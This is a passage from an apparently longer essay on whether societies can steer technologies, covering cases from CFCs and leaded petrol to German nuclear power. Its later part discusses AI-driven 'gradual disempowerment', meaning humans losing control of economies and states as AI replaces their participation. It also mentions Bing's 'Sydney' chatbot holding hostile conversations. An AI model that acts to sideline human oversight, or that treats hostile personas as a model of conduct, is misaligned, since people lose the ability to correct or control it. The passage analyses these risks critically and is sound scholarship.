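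Simultaneous invention is much weaker evidence about what people will do with a technology once they have it. The telephone is one of the most famous cases, because lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the American patent office on the same day in 1876. But countries then organised it differently. Private companies built the American network, and the largest of them came to dominate it. In Germany the post office ran the telephones from the start, and the French government took over the private networks in 1889. By 1914 the United States had about ten telephones for every hundred people, and France had about one. Americans were richer than the French, but not ten times richer. From 1893, a company in Budapest used telephone lines to read the news and play concerts to its subscribers, decades before they could buy a radio.

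## When have societies stopped or redirected a technology?

France and the United States organised their telephones differently from the beginning, but changing a technology that millions of people already rely on is a harder test of whether anyone can steer it. The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries gave up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and hairspray. The treaty's success is evidence against the most pessimistic views of whether technology can be controlled. But it is evidence of collective control only if a shared aim brought it about, and some of the treaty's supporters expected to make money from it.

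### How countries gave up CFCs

Chemists at General Motors developed CFCs in the 1920s as nontoxic, nonflammable refrigerants. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that the gases drift into the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

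The largest producer of CFCs was the American company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant danger, while warning that restrictions would threaten an industry with 200,000 American workers. In 1975 one of its customers, Johnson Wax, announced without waiting for that research that it would take CFCs out of its spray cans. Other companies followed, and in 1978 the American government banned most aerosol uses. DuPont and its rivals now had more factories than they needed, so they could not raise their prices in real terms for more than a decade.

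Public interest then faded. In the early 1980s scientists lowered their estimates of future ozone loss. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were on sale. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning every spring, much faster than anyone had predicted. The next year DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would seriously damage the ozone layer, and the company endorsed international limits. In September 1987 governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

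Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs because substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price and few of its rivals could afford the research and factories needed to make them. But only governments could create that market, by removing the cheaper CFCs from sale. According to Smith (1998), DuPont had led the industry's opposition until 1986 and then lobbied for a binding agreement. Commercial interest doesn't fully explain this reversal, however, because substitutes had also been more expensive in 1980, when DuPont saw their price as a reason to abandon them. They became attractive once the company expected the public and regulators to force it out of CFCs anyway, so the campaign against CFCs helped create DuPont's commercial interest in an agreement.

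American diplomats also had an easier decision than the councils of the ten towns that shared a lake. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained by giving up CFCs even if no other country had. The Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs* reported in 1994 that the Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of ridding the country of CFCs at $45 billion up to 2075, with businesses bearing much of it. The agency estimated savings of $32 trillion from less skin cancer, less crop damage and other benefits. Even if it had overestimated the savings a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the cost.

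Other countries needed more persuasion. The members of the treaty agreed not to trade CFCs with countries outside it, which made staying out less attractive. *The Refrigerator Revolution* explains that they later brought the deadline forward, so that industrial countries had to stop production by 1996 and developing countries had ten more years. Richer members also pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. Governments agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

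Companies kept much of the control over what replaced CFCs. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they depended on the producers to find out which substitutes were possible. Thirteen producers, and later seventeen, shared the cost of safety tests while competing to sell the substitutes. They favoured close chemical relatives of CFCs. Some still damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did, and others were harmless to ozone but were powerful greenhouse gases. Governments eventually had to restrict both kinds, and did not agree to cut the second until 2016.

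### Has the ozone layer recovered?

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of the substances that deplete ozone, according to the Ozone Secretariat. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) predicted that ozone would return to its 1980 level in about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

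The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to the UN's weather agency, WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to the weather, and reports that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as many ozone-destroying chemicals as in 2000.

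People have also broken the rules and found gaps in them. Scientists monitoring the atmosphere discovered large emissions of CFC-11, a gas no country had reported making. They traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell substantially. A legal exemption may do more lasting harm. It lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. The treaty's negotiators allowed this because they expected the use to shrink and only about 0.5 per cent to leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, found that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent typically escapes. They estimate that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, to 2073.

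Part of the growth comes from making substitutes for the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. Roden would recognise the pattern, since the people who wrote the rules did not foresee the new use. But governments can still close this gap in the rules, and seven years is a modest delay for a problem that would otherwise have kept getting worse. Not every delay is a failure of control, either. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* notes that scientists moved one forecast of recovery from 2049 to 2066 partly because they had changed their models.

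### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol took far longer to stop. An engine gets more power from its fuel by compressing it harder, but this can make the fuel burn unevenly and the engine knock. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors who later helped to develop CFCs, found that a small amount of a lead compound prevented knocking. Midgley knew that alcohol also worked, but no company could own it.

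In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive for leaded gasoline, and several cities and states banned the fuel. After public warnings in 1925, the manufacturers suspended sales while a government committee examined garage workers and drivers. Within months the committee reported that it had found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended further studies, most of which the government left to the industry. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had been measuring lead in rocks and seawater, argued that Americans carried about a hundred times more lead in their bodies than was natural.

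The first effective limits on leaded petrol had as much to do with smog as with lead poisoning. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut exhaust pollution by about 90 per cent. Carmakers chose to use catalytic converters, which lead ruins. So from 1974 large American filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol, and most new cars from 1975 could use nothing else. Carmakers gave these cars a narrow filler pipe that the nozzle of a leaded pump would not fit. Demand for leaded petrol fell as people scrapped their old cars, so drivers did not have to change fuels all at once. Arthur's farmers were locked in because each lost something by switching first, but drivers avoided that problem because filling stations sold both fuels.

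The Environmental Protection Agency also began limiting lead in petrol to protect people's health. The manufacturers took it to court and lost in 1976. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent. Much of the fall came from reducing lead in petrol, though can makers also stopped using lead solder in food cans.

Japan had almost eliminated leaded petrol by the early 1980s, and the United States banned it for road vehicles in 1996. More than a hundred countries were still using it in 2002, when the United Nations started a campaign to help them phase it out. Some needed to rebuild old refineries, and in others officials had reasons to delay. In 2010 Innospec, the last large manufacturer of the lead additive, admitted bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July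 2021, though many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

General Motors had profited from leaded petrol for decades, but by 1970 it had sold its share in the business and wanted unleaded fuel for its catalytic converters. Its interests then matched those of the doctors it had once opposed. Carmakers everywhere later adopted similar engines, and there was little advantage in keeping leaded petrol. People eventually corrected the technology, but the case hardly passes the steerability test if the response is measured from 1925. A child who grew up beside a busy road in 1950 did not benefit from a ban that came when she was middle-aged.

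### Why did American and European farmers plant different crops?

Genetically modified crops come close to a natural experiment, because companies offered much the same seeds to farmers in the United States and Europe, two rich regions with different institutions. US officials decided in 1986 to regulate these crops under existing laws, while the European Community passed a separate law for genetically modified organisms in 1990. American farmers began planting modified soya and maize on a large scale in 1996, with some varieties that survived a weedkiller and others that produced a protein that killed insects.

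In 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating infected beef, after years of official assurances that it was safe. This gave Europeans good reason to distrust assurances about genetically modified food. Campaigners blocked shipments of American soya, supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products, and in June 1999 five governments announced that they would hold up new approvals, which they did until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the delay in 2006, but few European farmers planted modified crops even after the ruling. In 2015 the European Union allowed its members to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half did so.

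Genetically modified varieties now cover more than 90 per cent of American land under maize, soya and cotton. European farmers grow only one modified maize variety, mostly in Spain, on less than 1 per cent of the continent's maize fields. This difference is hard to explain if technology follows its own course. Europe did not lack expertise or commercial interest. The German company BASF developed modified crops, but in 2012 it moved the headquarters of that business to North Carolina because it saw no market at home.

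The experiment is imperfect because the insect that the modified maize resists is a much worse pest in Spain than in northern Europe, where many farmers had little to gain from the crop. In 2016 the American National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that modified crops had made yields grow faster in the United States. Europe therefore gave up fairly little by limiting these crops, and nobody can say whether it would have kept limiting them if American harvests had doubled. Its restraint was also incomplete, because European farmers feed their animals large quantities of imported soya, most of it modified.

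The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman suggested in 2004 that European chemical companies had less reason to fight the restrictions because modified crops might replace the pesticides they sold. Even so, the restrictions are one of the better examples of a collective intention, because governments, shops and campaigners planned around a shared aim and held to it against pressure from abroad. Their reasons may have been poor, since scientific reviews have not found the approved crops more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones.

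### Carbon dioxide

Almost every government has declared an aim for the climate, but global emissions have not fallen accordingly. In 1992 more than 150 governments signed a convention to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Burning fossil fuels released about 25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2000. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, 0.4 per cent less than in 2025. Including deforestation and other changes in land use, however, the total is likely to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. The air will contain about 428 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2026, compared with about 356 in 1992.

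The negotiating methods that worked for CFCs have worked less well for fossil fuels, mainly because many more people would have to change what they do. One company had almost a quarter of the world's capacity for making CFCs, and the gases were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Fossil fuels heat homes, move goods and make steel in every country. If the United States and the European Union stopped burning them, about four-fifths of global emissions from them would continue.

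Sunstein adds that the calculation of national interest came out differently for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emissions targets for industrial countries. American officials estimated that it would cost the United States more than the country gained, even if everyone else complied. The Senate never ratified it. Such estimates depend on how much weight officials give to harm in other countries and later decades, so they reflect choices about aims as well as facts.

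The governments that signed in 1992 also had less of a collective intention than their signatures suggest. On Bratman's account, people share an intention only if their detailed plans mesh. These governments all wanted a stable climate, but they had not agreed on who would cut emissions, by how much, or who would pay. The industrial countries accepted only a vague aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, with no penalty for missing it.

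Efforts to cut emissions have had some success. Growth in total emissions slowed from 1.7 per cent a year in one decade to 0.3 per cent a year in the next, and CSIRO counts 40 economies that significantly cut their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while growing richer. It projects that extra solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will offset about two-thirds of the growth in emissions from rising demand in 2026. Governments deserve some of the credit because their policies helped make those technologies cheap. The small fall projected for fossil emissions in 2026 is weaker evidence of deliberate change, because it also reflects a shortage of oil after the conflict in Iran. Earlier falls followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, the financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, and emissions rose again each time.

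Carbon dioxide also stays in the air for a very long time, so slowing the growth of emissions is not enough. When a country halves its lead emissions, the amount of lead in its air soon falls. If the whole world halved its carbon dioxide emissions, the concentration might stop rising for a while, but it would not return to its 1992 level.

### Nuclear weapons and human cloning

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them when he spoke, and nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Sweden gave up a serious programme in the 1960s. These decisions are evidence against the view that no one can resist a technology that gives an overwhelming military advantage.

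However, Kennedy was describing a danger he hoped to prevent, so his warning is not a reliable forecast of what would have happened without any effort. Most countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which they accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty has held partly because powerful countries, which have kept their own weapons, wanted it to. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted few rivals. The Americans promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. But North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

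Dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and no birth of a cloned human has been confirmed. But hardly anyone stood to gain from cloning people. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts, so doctors who tried the method on people would have risked many miscarriages and sick children, and infertile couples already had other treatments. The technical obstacle may be getting smaller, since scientists in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018. The bans would face a stronger test if cloning were safe and parents wanted it.

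### Supersonic flight and German reactors

Aircraft flying faster than sound produce a boom that people can hear for many miles. In 1964 the American government sent jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test residents' reactions, and by the end about a quarter said they could not learn to live with the noise. In 1973 the aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land. Congress had already stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner, so the rule mainly hurt the British and French makers of Concorde. Residents got what they wanted without facing opposition from a large American manufacturer.

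That changed when American companies began designing new supersonic aircraft. In January 2025 Boom Supersonic flew a small test plane faster than sound and reported that no boom reached the ground. In June President Donald Trump ordered the regulator to repeal the ban and set noise limits instead. The new limits will serve the ban's original aim as well as the ban did if they keep people's homes quiet, but otherwise residents of places like Oklahoma City will lose the protection from sonic booms that their parents won.

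German campaigners against nuclear power had to overcome much stronger opposition from producers. They had protested since the 1970s, and in 2000 a government that included the Green Party agreed with the electricity companies to phase it out. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, when they supplied about 22 per cent of Germany's electricity, but reversed its decision after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. Parliament approved the new timetable by 513 votes to 79. The companies sued and eventually received about €2.4 billion in compensation. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

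Germany's exit from nuclear power is strong evidence that a democracy can abandon a mature technology even when doing so causes considerable harm. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that utilities had replaced most of the lost power by burning more fossil fuel, and that the additional pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. By the time the last reactors closed, most Germans polled thought the exit was a mistake. The plan had become hard to reverse, because the companies had stopped training staff and ordering fuel for reactors they expected to shut.

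### Did Japan give up the gun?

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan had voluntarily gone back from guns to swords, and he offered this as proof that people can turn away from an advanced weapon. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers, and armies used them decisively. The Tokugawa shoguns later restricted production. Perrin thought they succeeded partly because the warrior class valued swords and despised a weapon that let a farmer kill a nobleman.

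Historians of Japan raised serious objections. Conrad Totman pointed out that the shoguns had ended a long period of civil war, so there was much less use for guns of any kind. Regional lords kept their arsenals, and warriors still practised with firearms. David Howell later showed that guns were common among villagers and that officials licensed them. Japan neglected military firearms during a long peace but never gave up guns.

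The shoguns did restrict guns, but they did so to prevent rebellion, and they didn't ask the farmers or the lords to agree. So even if Perrin were right about the guns, Japan would be an example of a ruler controlling a technology, much like the Chinese emperors' silk monopoly.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Use when action began | Who decided | Substitutes | Who had to comply | What rivals could gain | Time taken | Result |
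|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Worldwide | Governments, by treaty | Available within years, but dearer | About 17 large producers, then their customers | Cheap sales, limited by trade rules | 1974 warning to 2010 global ban | 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances phased out |
| Leaded petrol | Almost all petrol cars | National governments | Better refining, other additives | Refineries and a few additive makers | Slightly cheaper fuel | 1925 to 2021 | No country sells it for cars |
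| Modified crops in Europe | Very little | EU and national governments | Ordinary seed | Seed companies and farmers | Modest savings for farmers | About 3 years | Under 1% of maize fields |
| Carbon dioxide | Every country | Almost all governments | Cheap for electricity, harder for steel | Billions of people | Cheaper energy and goods | 34 years so far | Fossil emissions up about half since 2000 |
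| Nuclear weapons | Four countries | Superpowers and treaty members | Protection by an ally | Governments | Large military advantage | Since 1968 | Nine countries |
| Human cloning | None | National governments | Fertility treatment | Clinics and laboratories | Very little | A few years | No confirmed birth |
| Supersonic flight over the US | Military aircraft | Congress and the regulator | Slower airliners | A few manufacturers and airlines | Faster journeys | 1964 to 1973 | Ban lasted five decades before the repeal order |
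| German nuclear power | 22% of electricity in 2010 | Parliament | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Four companies | Reliable low-carbon power | 2000 to 2023 | All reactors closed |
| Japanese firearms | Large armies | Shoguns | Swords and bows | Gunsmiths and lords | Little until foreign fleets came | Several decades | Fewer military guns, many in villages |

### Why some attempts worked better than others

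The number of people who had to comply seems to matter more than how common the technology was. CFCs and leaded petrol were used all over the world, but governments could control them by regulating a small number of factories. Carbon dioxide comes from a vast number of chimneys and exhaust pipes. Regulators can still target a smaller group, such as the companies that extract coal and oil, but those companies are rich and some belong to governments.

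Substitutes matter too, but they don't have to exist at the start. DuPont put its CFC alternatives aside when it expected no market for them and returned to them when it expected a law restricting CFCs. Governments similarly created demand for unleaded petrol. Customers could keep their refrigerators and cars, so campaigners didn't have to persuade them to give up either. Reducing the need for cars would be much harder.

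Acting early is easier, as Collingridge thought, and Europe restricted genetically modified crops before its farmers depended on them. But societies may have less time to act in future. Springer Nature Research Communities' *AI is already here* (2026) cites research on 130 technologies in 228 countries, which found that newer, smaller and simpler technologies generally spread faster. Societies can still succeed after a late start, as they did with leaded petrol.

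In these cases, the ability to act collectively also came from particular arrangements. The ozone treaty gave poor countries money, gave every country a reason to join, and required scientists to report at least every four years so that governments could tighten the rules as they learned more. The climate convention also has regular meetings and scientific reports, but it lacks an agreed division of the work and any equivalent of the trade limits that made it expensive to stay outside the ozone treaty.

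### Shared aims and convenient interests

A restraint on a technology is weak evidence of collective control if somebody powerful wanted it anyway, and stronger evidence if it held against the wishes of the companies and officials with the most to lose. Germany's nuclear exit is the strongest evidence in the table because it went ahead despite opposition from the utilities and the high cost to the country. Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops comes second. Both decisions are among the most disputed, and many scientists think at least one of them was a mistake.

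Campaigners and scientists were the first to seek an end to CFCs and leaded petrol, and companies joined them once it was profitable. The campaigners still achieved their aim, even if companies complied only for the money. But the same aim may fail where nobody can make compliance profitable, or at least bearable.

### What nine chosen cases leave out

These cases are famous because something interesting happened, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Another writer might have chosen the American prohibition of alcohol, which lasted from 1920 to 1933 and enriched smugglers, or asbestos, which the Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban in 1989 before a court overturned most of the rule. A fair sample would include every technology that some government seriously tried to restrict, including attempts that never became law. No one has compiled such a list, and it would be hard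 to decide what belonged on it.

The cases also differ greatly in how much people gave up. People lost little by forgoing reproductive cloning, and most Europeans never noticed the restrictions on growing genetically modified maize. Success with such technologies is poor evidence that a country could refuse one that doubled its income. Nuclear weapons are the main counterexample, since most countries have gone without them despite the enormous advantage they offer. However, many of those countries had an ally that promised to use nuclear weapons on their behalf.

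Finally, a restraint lasts only as long as people keep enforcing it. The Tokugawa restrictions had become a liability by 1853, and the American ban on supersonic flight over land lasted until a president decided to end it. In December 2025 European negotiators agreed to treat many gene-edited plants much like ordinary ones, although they kept stricter rules for crops with genes from other species. Steering a technology includes being able to lift a restriction when the group's aims or knowledge change, and a ban that nobody could repeal would also be outside the group's control. These reversals therefore need not mean, as a determinist might say, that the technologies were bound to prevail.

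## Does AI remove the human participation that kept systems in check?

Societies have been able to restrain technologies partly because technologies needed people. Somebody had to run the CFC factories, sell the leaded petrol and plant the modified maize, so governments and campaigners always had someone to persuade, pay or fine. AI differs because it might do much of this work itself. That would be second-degree separation (little or no human participation) across whole economies.

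Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies this way even if no AI system ever rebelled, or left human society as Roden's disconnected agents would. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present partly because people push for what they want by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems need people to run, so whoever manages them has to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. They think this second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI did the work, managers would lose that reason to look after people. Deliberate pressure would weaken too, since strikes have little effect on an employer who no longer needs workers.

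### An economy that doesn't need workers

Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas help to produce it for wages, which they spend on things such as coffee. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, a share that has hardly changed in a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies supply coffee without anyone having to vote for it because the people who want it have money, and most of them have money because employers need their work.

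Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to jobs that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may learn the new jobs too. They include a simple model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines take over one task after another. Wages rise at first, then collapse before machines take over the last task. If the model is right, rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

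People could also grow richer while losing influence. Suppose households account for 70 of every 100 dollars spent in an economy. The economy then grows tenfold, and companies that run AI systems do most of the new spending, on each other's products. Households might now spend 140 dollars out of 1,000. They can buy twice as much as before, but they account for only 14 per cent of sales, so sellers have less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI companies can outbid them.

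This part of the argument is weakest on ownership. Even if wages fell to zero, someone would still receive the profits, as shareholders, pension funds and governments do now. A country that gave every citizen a share in its AI companies could keep household spending high. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners would keep control, because firms that let AI make their decisions would outcompete firms that didn't, through the kind of competitive selection Dafoe described. They also mention the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were also people, so the example shows that new owners can displace old ones but falls well short of showing that humans could stop owning things.

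### A state that doesn't need citizens

Governments depend on their people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets its income from oil or a similar source and needs little from its citizens. Many rentier states give their people money but little political power. Norway is an exception, because it already had strong parties, courts and trade unions when it found oil in 1969, and it is still a democracy. Oil seems to help autocrats stay in power more than it harms established democracies, so the comparison is most worrying for countries whose citizens have yet to win their rights.

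Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, members of an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Armed drones would offer no such protection unless their designers had made them reject unlawful orders, and a government planning a coup would be very unlikely to request that feature.

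Australia removed a human check from its welfare system with much cruder technology than AI. Officials used to investigate about 20,000 cases a year in which people on benefits had reported less income than their tax records showed. Under a scheme later known as Robodebt, computers spread each person's annual income evenly over the year and sent out up to 20,000 debt notices a week. Many people with irregular earnings owed nothing. This supports Kulveit and colleagues, since the officials had been catching mistakes that nobody caught once they were gone. Other checks still worked, but they took about four years. People complained, journalists and lawyers took up their cases, and in 2019 the government conceded in court that the method was unlawful. It later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

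Removing officials can also give more power to whoever is left. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a software "minister" called Diella, which was supposed to award public contracts without taking bribes. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for it. If Diella had worked as Rama announced, power over contracts would have passed from many officials to one politician and a few programmers.

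### How problems could spread

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to pass them on, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation. Their early example is Sydney, the name Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave itself in 2023 during emotional and sometimes hostile conversations. Users posted the conversations online, other companies trained models on internet text, and some of those models will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But people shared the conversations because they found them funny or alarming, so Sydney is poor evidence that a culture could continue without people.

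Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence that lets one system correct another, as when a government regulates an industry, can also spread harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to influence both governments and smokers. A remedy for one problem can also cause another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody would be poor, but the government would control its citizens' livelihoods and no longer depend on their taxes.

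People who depend on the state can still have political power. Many pensioners live mainly on public money and do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. However, a large working population pays for their pensions and expects to draw its own one day. No democracy has yet had an electorate in which almost everyone depended on a state funded entirely by a few companies.

### Would people let it happen?

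Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario reduces people to onlookers and contains only feedback loops that make matters worse. These are reinforcing loops, in which a change leads to more of the same, as when AI companies spend their profits on lobbying that brings them more profits. Jedlička finds no balancing loops, in which a change provokes a reaction against it, as when layoffs turn voters against AI.

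He emphasises that people act on what they believe is happening, right or wrong. Workers may organise against AI because they blame it for layoffs that bad management caused. Marx's theory of class conflict helped produce class conflict once political parties adopted it. A widely believed theory that people are losing control to AI might therefore create a movement that prevents that loss.

Jedlička also expects AI to divide people. He cites a 2026 study in which children became strongly attached to robots in their homes within days, although the robots couldn't speak. He expects some people to defend AI systems because they grow fond of them or earn a living from them, and others to resent software that watches them and tells them what to do. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals", with different results in Europe, China and the United States because their institutions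 differ. This counts against the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that the loss of control would be global.

Jedlička is a little unfair to them. They propose several balancing measures, including taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and faster democratic procedures, and they say that people can still intervene. But they neglect the political fights such measures would cause, apart from predicting that a state with AI police could stop protests before they grew. He is right that this is a large omission. Still, people can fight a technology and lose, as the Luddites did. The British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the mill owners kept their machines.

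Recent strikes suggest that both sides may be right, but about different periods. In 2023 American film and television writers struck for 148 days. The studios agreed that AI could not count as a writer and that they could not require writers to use it. Video game actors then struck for almost 11 months, until June 2025, and won the right to refuse digital copies of their voices and bodies. These strikes are balancing loops of the kind Jedlička describes. They worked because the studios still needed writers and actors, a condition that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. If workers wait until a company can manage without them, they will have much less to bargain with.

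Jedlička thinks people may act early enough. He describes a "social singularity", a point at which the mere expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society so much that people redirect AI before it arrives. There are some signs of such a reaction, even within the industry. Fortune (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. But Jedlička doesn't specify how strong this reaction would have to be. He also concedes that a gradual decline could go on for a long time before a revolt interrupted it, and that people could still lose control permanently. His paper makes a smooth decline look less likely, but it gives little reason to think that the people who resist would win.

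### Were people in control before AI?

A follower of Ellul would say that this argument comes too late. In *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, Heystee (2023) calls something out of control if it acts against human purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back under them. He argues that technology already meets this definition, because modern societies pursue efficiency rather than any end that people have chosen. But he does not call it "rogue", since that would imply a conflict between people and their machines. Accountants, doctors and factory workers take part willingly, because schools and employers train people to want what technique can supply.

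Heystee thinks that people who warn about a future superintelligence, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, make three mistakes. They look for a particular machine that could be switched off, whereas technique is spread throughout society. They assume that people can still choose the safe parts of AI and leave out the rest. And by placing the danger in the future, they suggest that people are in control today.

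Heystee repeats Ellul's claim that nuclear research had to produce the bomb before it could produce power, to show that people can't accept some uses of a technology and reject others. The history doesn't support this. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before anyone exploded a nuclear bomb. The American army paid for the work because it wanted a bomb, but that was a wartime government's decision and the physics didn't require it.

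Kulveit and colleagues regard human participation as a safeguard. Heystee, who wrote two years before them, thinks it protects very little, because the participants have already learned to want efficiency. Robodebt gives each view some support. Officials had protected people from bad debts by doing their jobs properly, but other officials designed the scheme and defended it for years. Participation is a safeguard only if some of the participants are willing and able to object. Heystee accepts in a footnote that if enough individuals took a stand, they could change the direction of society. If so, a society that replaced those individuals with software would lose that chance to change direction, and AI would make a difference even on his view.

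### How quickly is work passing to AI?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether people take AI's power seriously and whether they take the obstacles to using it seriously. Many heads of AI companies, and some of their fiercest critics, see the power but not the obstacles. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. The paper favours taking both the power and the obstacles seriously. For example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but patients won't benefit until the drugs have been through trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

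If they are right, people will have more time to respond than the predictions of AI companies suggest. But gradual disempowerment does not have to be quick, and a society could still hand over its decisions in forty years instead of five. The obstacles that slow AI down also often give people a part in decisions, as when a doctor has to sign a prescription. Kapoor and colleagues defend institutions but want to reform them, and they criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars. A reform that removes a pointless delay may also remove somebody's chance to say no, so it matters which obstacles are removed.

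The best-documented case of work passing to AI comes from OpenAI, one of the companies that build it. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, AI programs that write and run software with little supervision. The agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a researcher worked. This figure measures only how long the agents were running, although Fortune described it as three days of research output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI had not shown a matching rise in scientific results.

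OpenAI published more detailed figures in November, in a follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents completed 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of AI a day.

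These figures show a rapid change, but they cover tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and people presumably keep the work they don't trust agents to do. The figures therefore don't mean that AI does 46 per cent of OpenAI's research. OpenAI is also an extreme case, since few employers have such cheap access to the best models or so many staff who know how to use them. In September, the company said that people still set its research priorities, judged the results and decided whether to release a system.

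Kapoor and colleagues doubt that agents can take over those decisions soon. They see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks whose answers a computer can check. When they asked agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. That result may not hold for long, because success rates at OpenAI have risen quickly, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

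AI can also give people more to do. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that engineering and coding made up over a quarter of the work that the company's agent Codex did for staff in business departments. Someone in a finance department who used to wait for a programmer can now build a small tool herself. She takes part in more of her company's work, even though software is also doing more of it.

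### What voters, workers and courts have done

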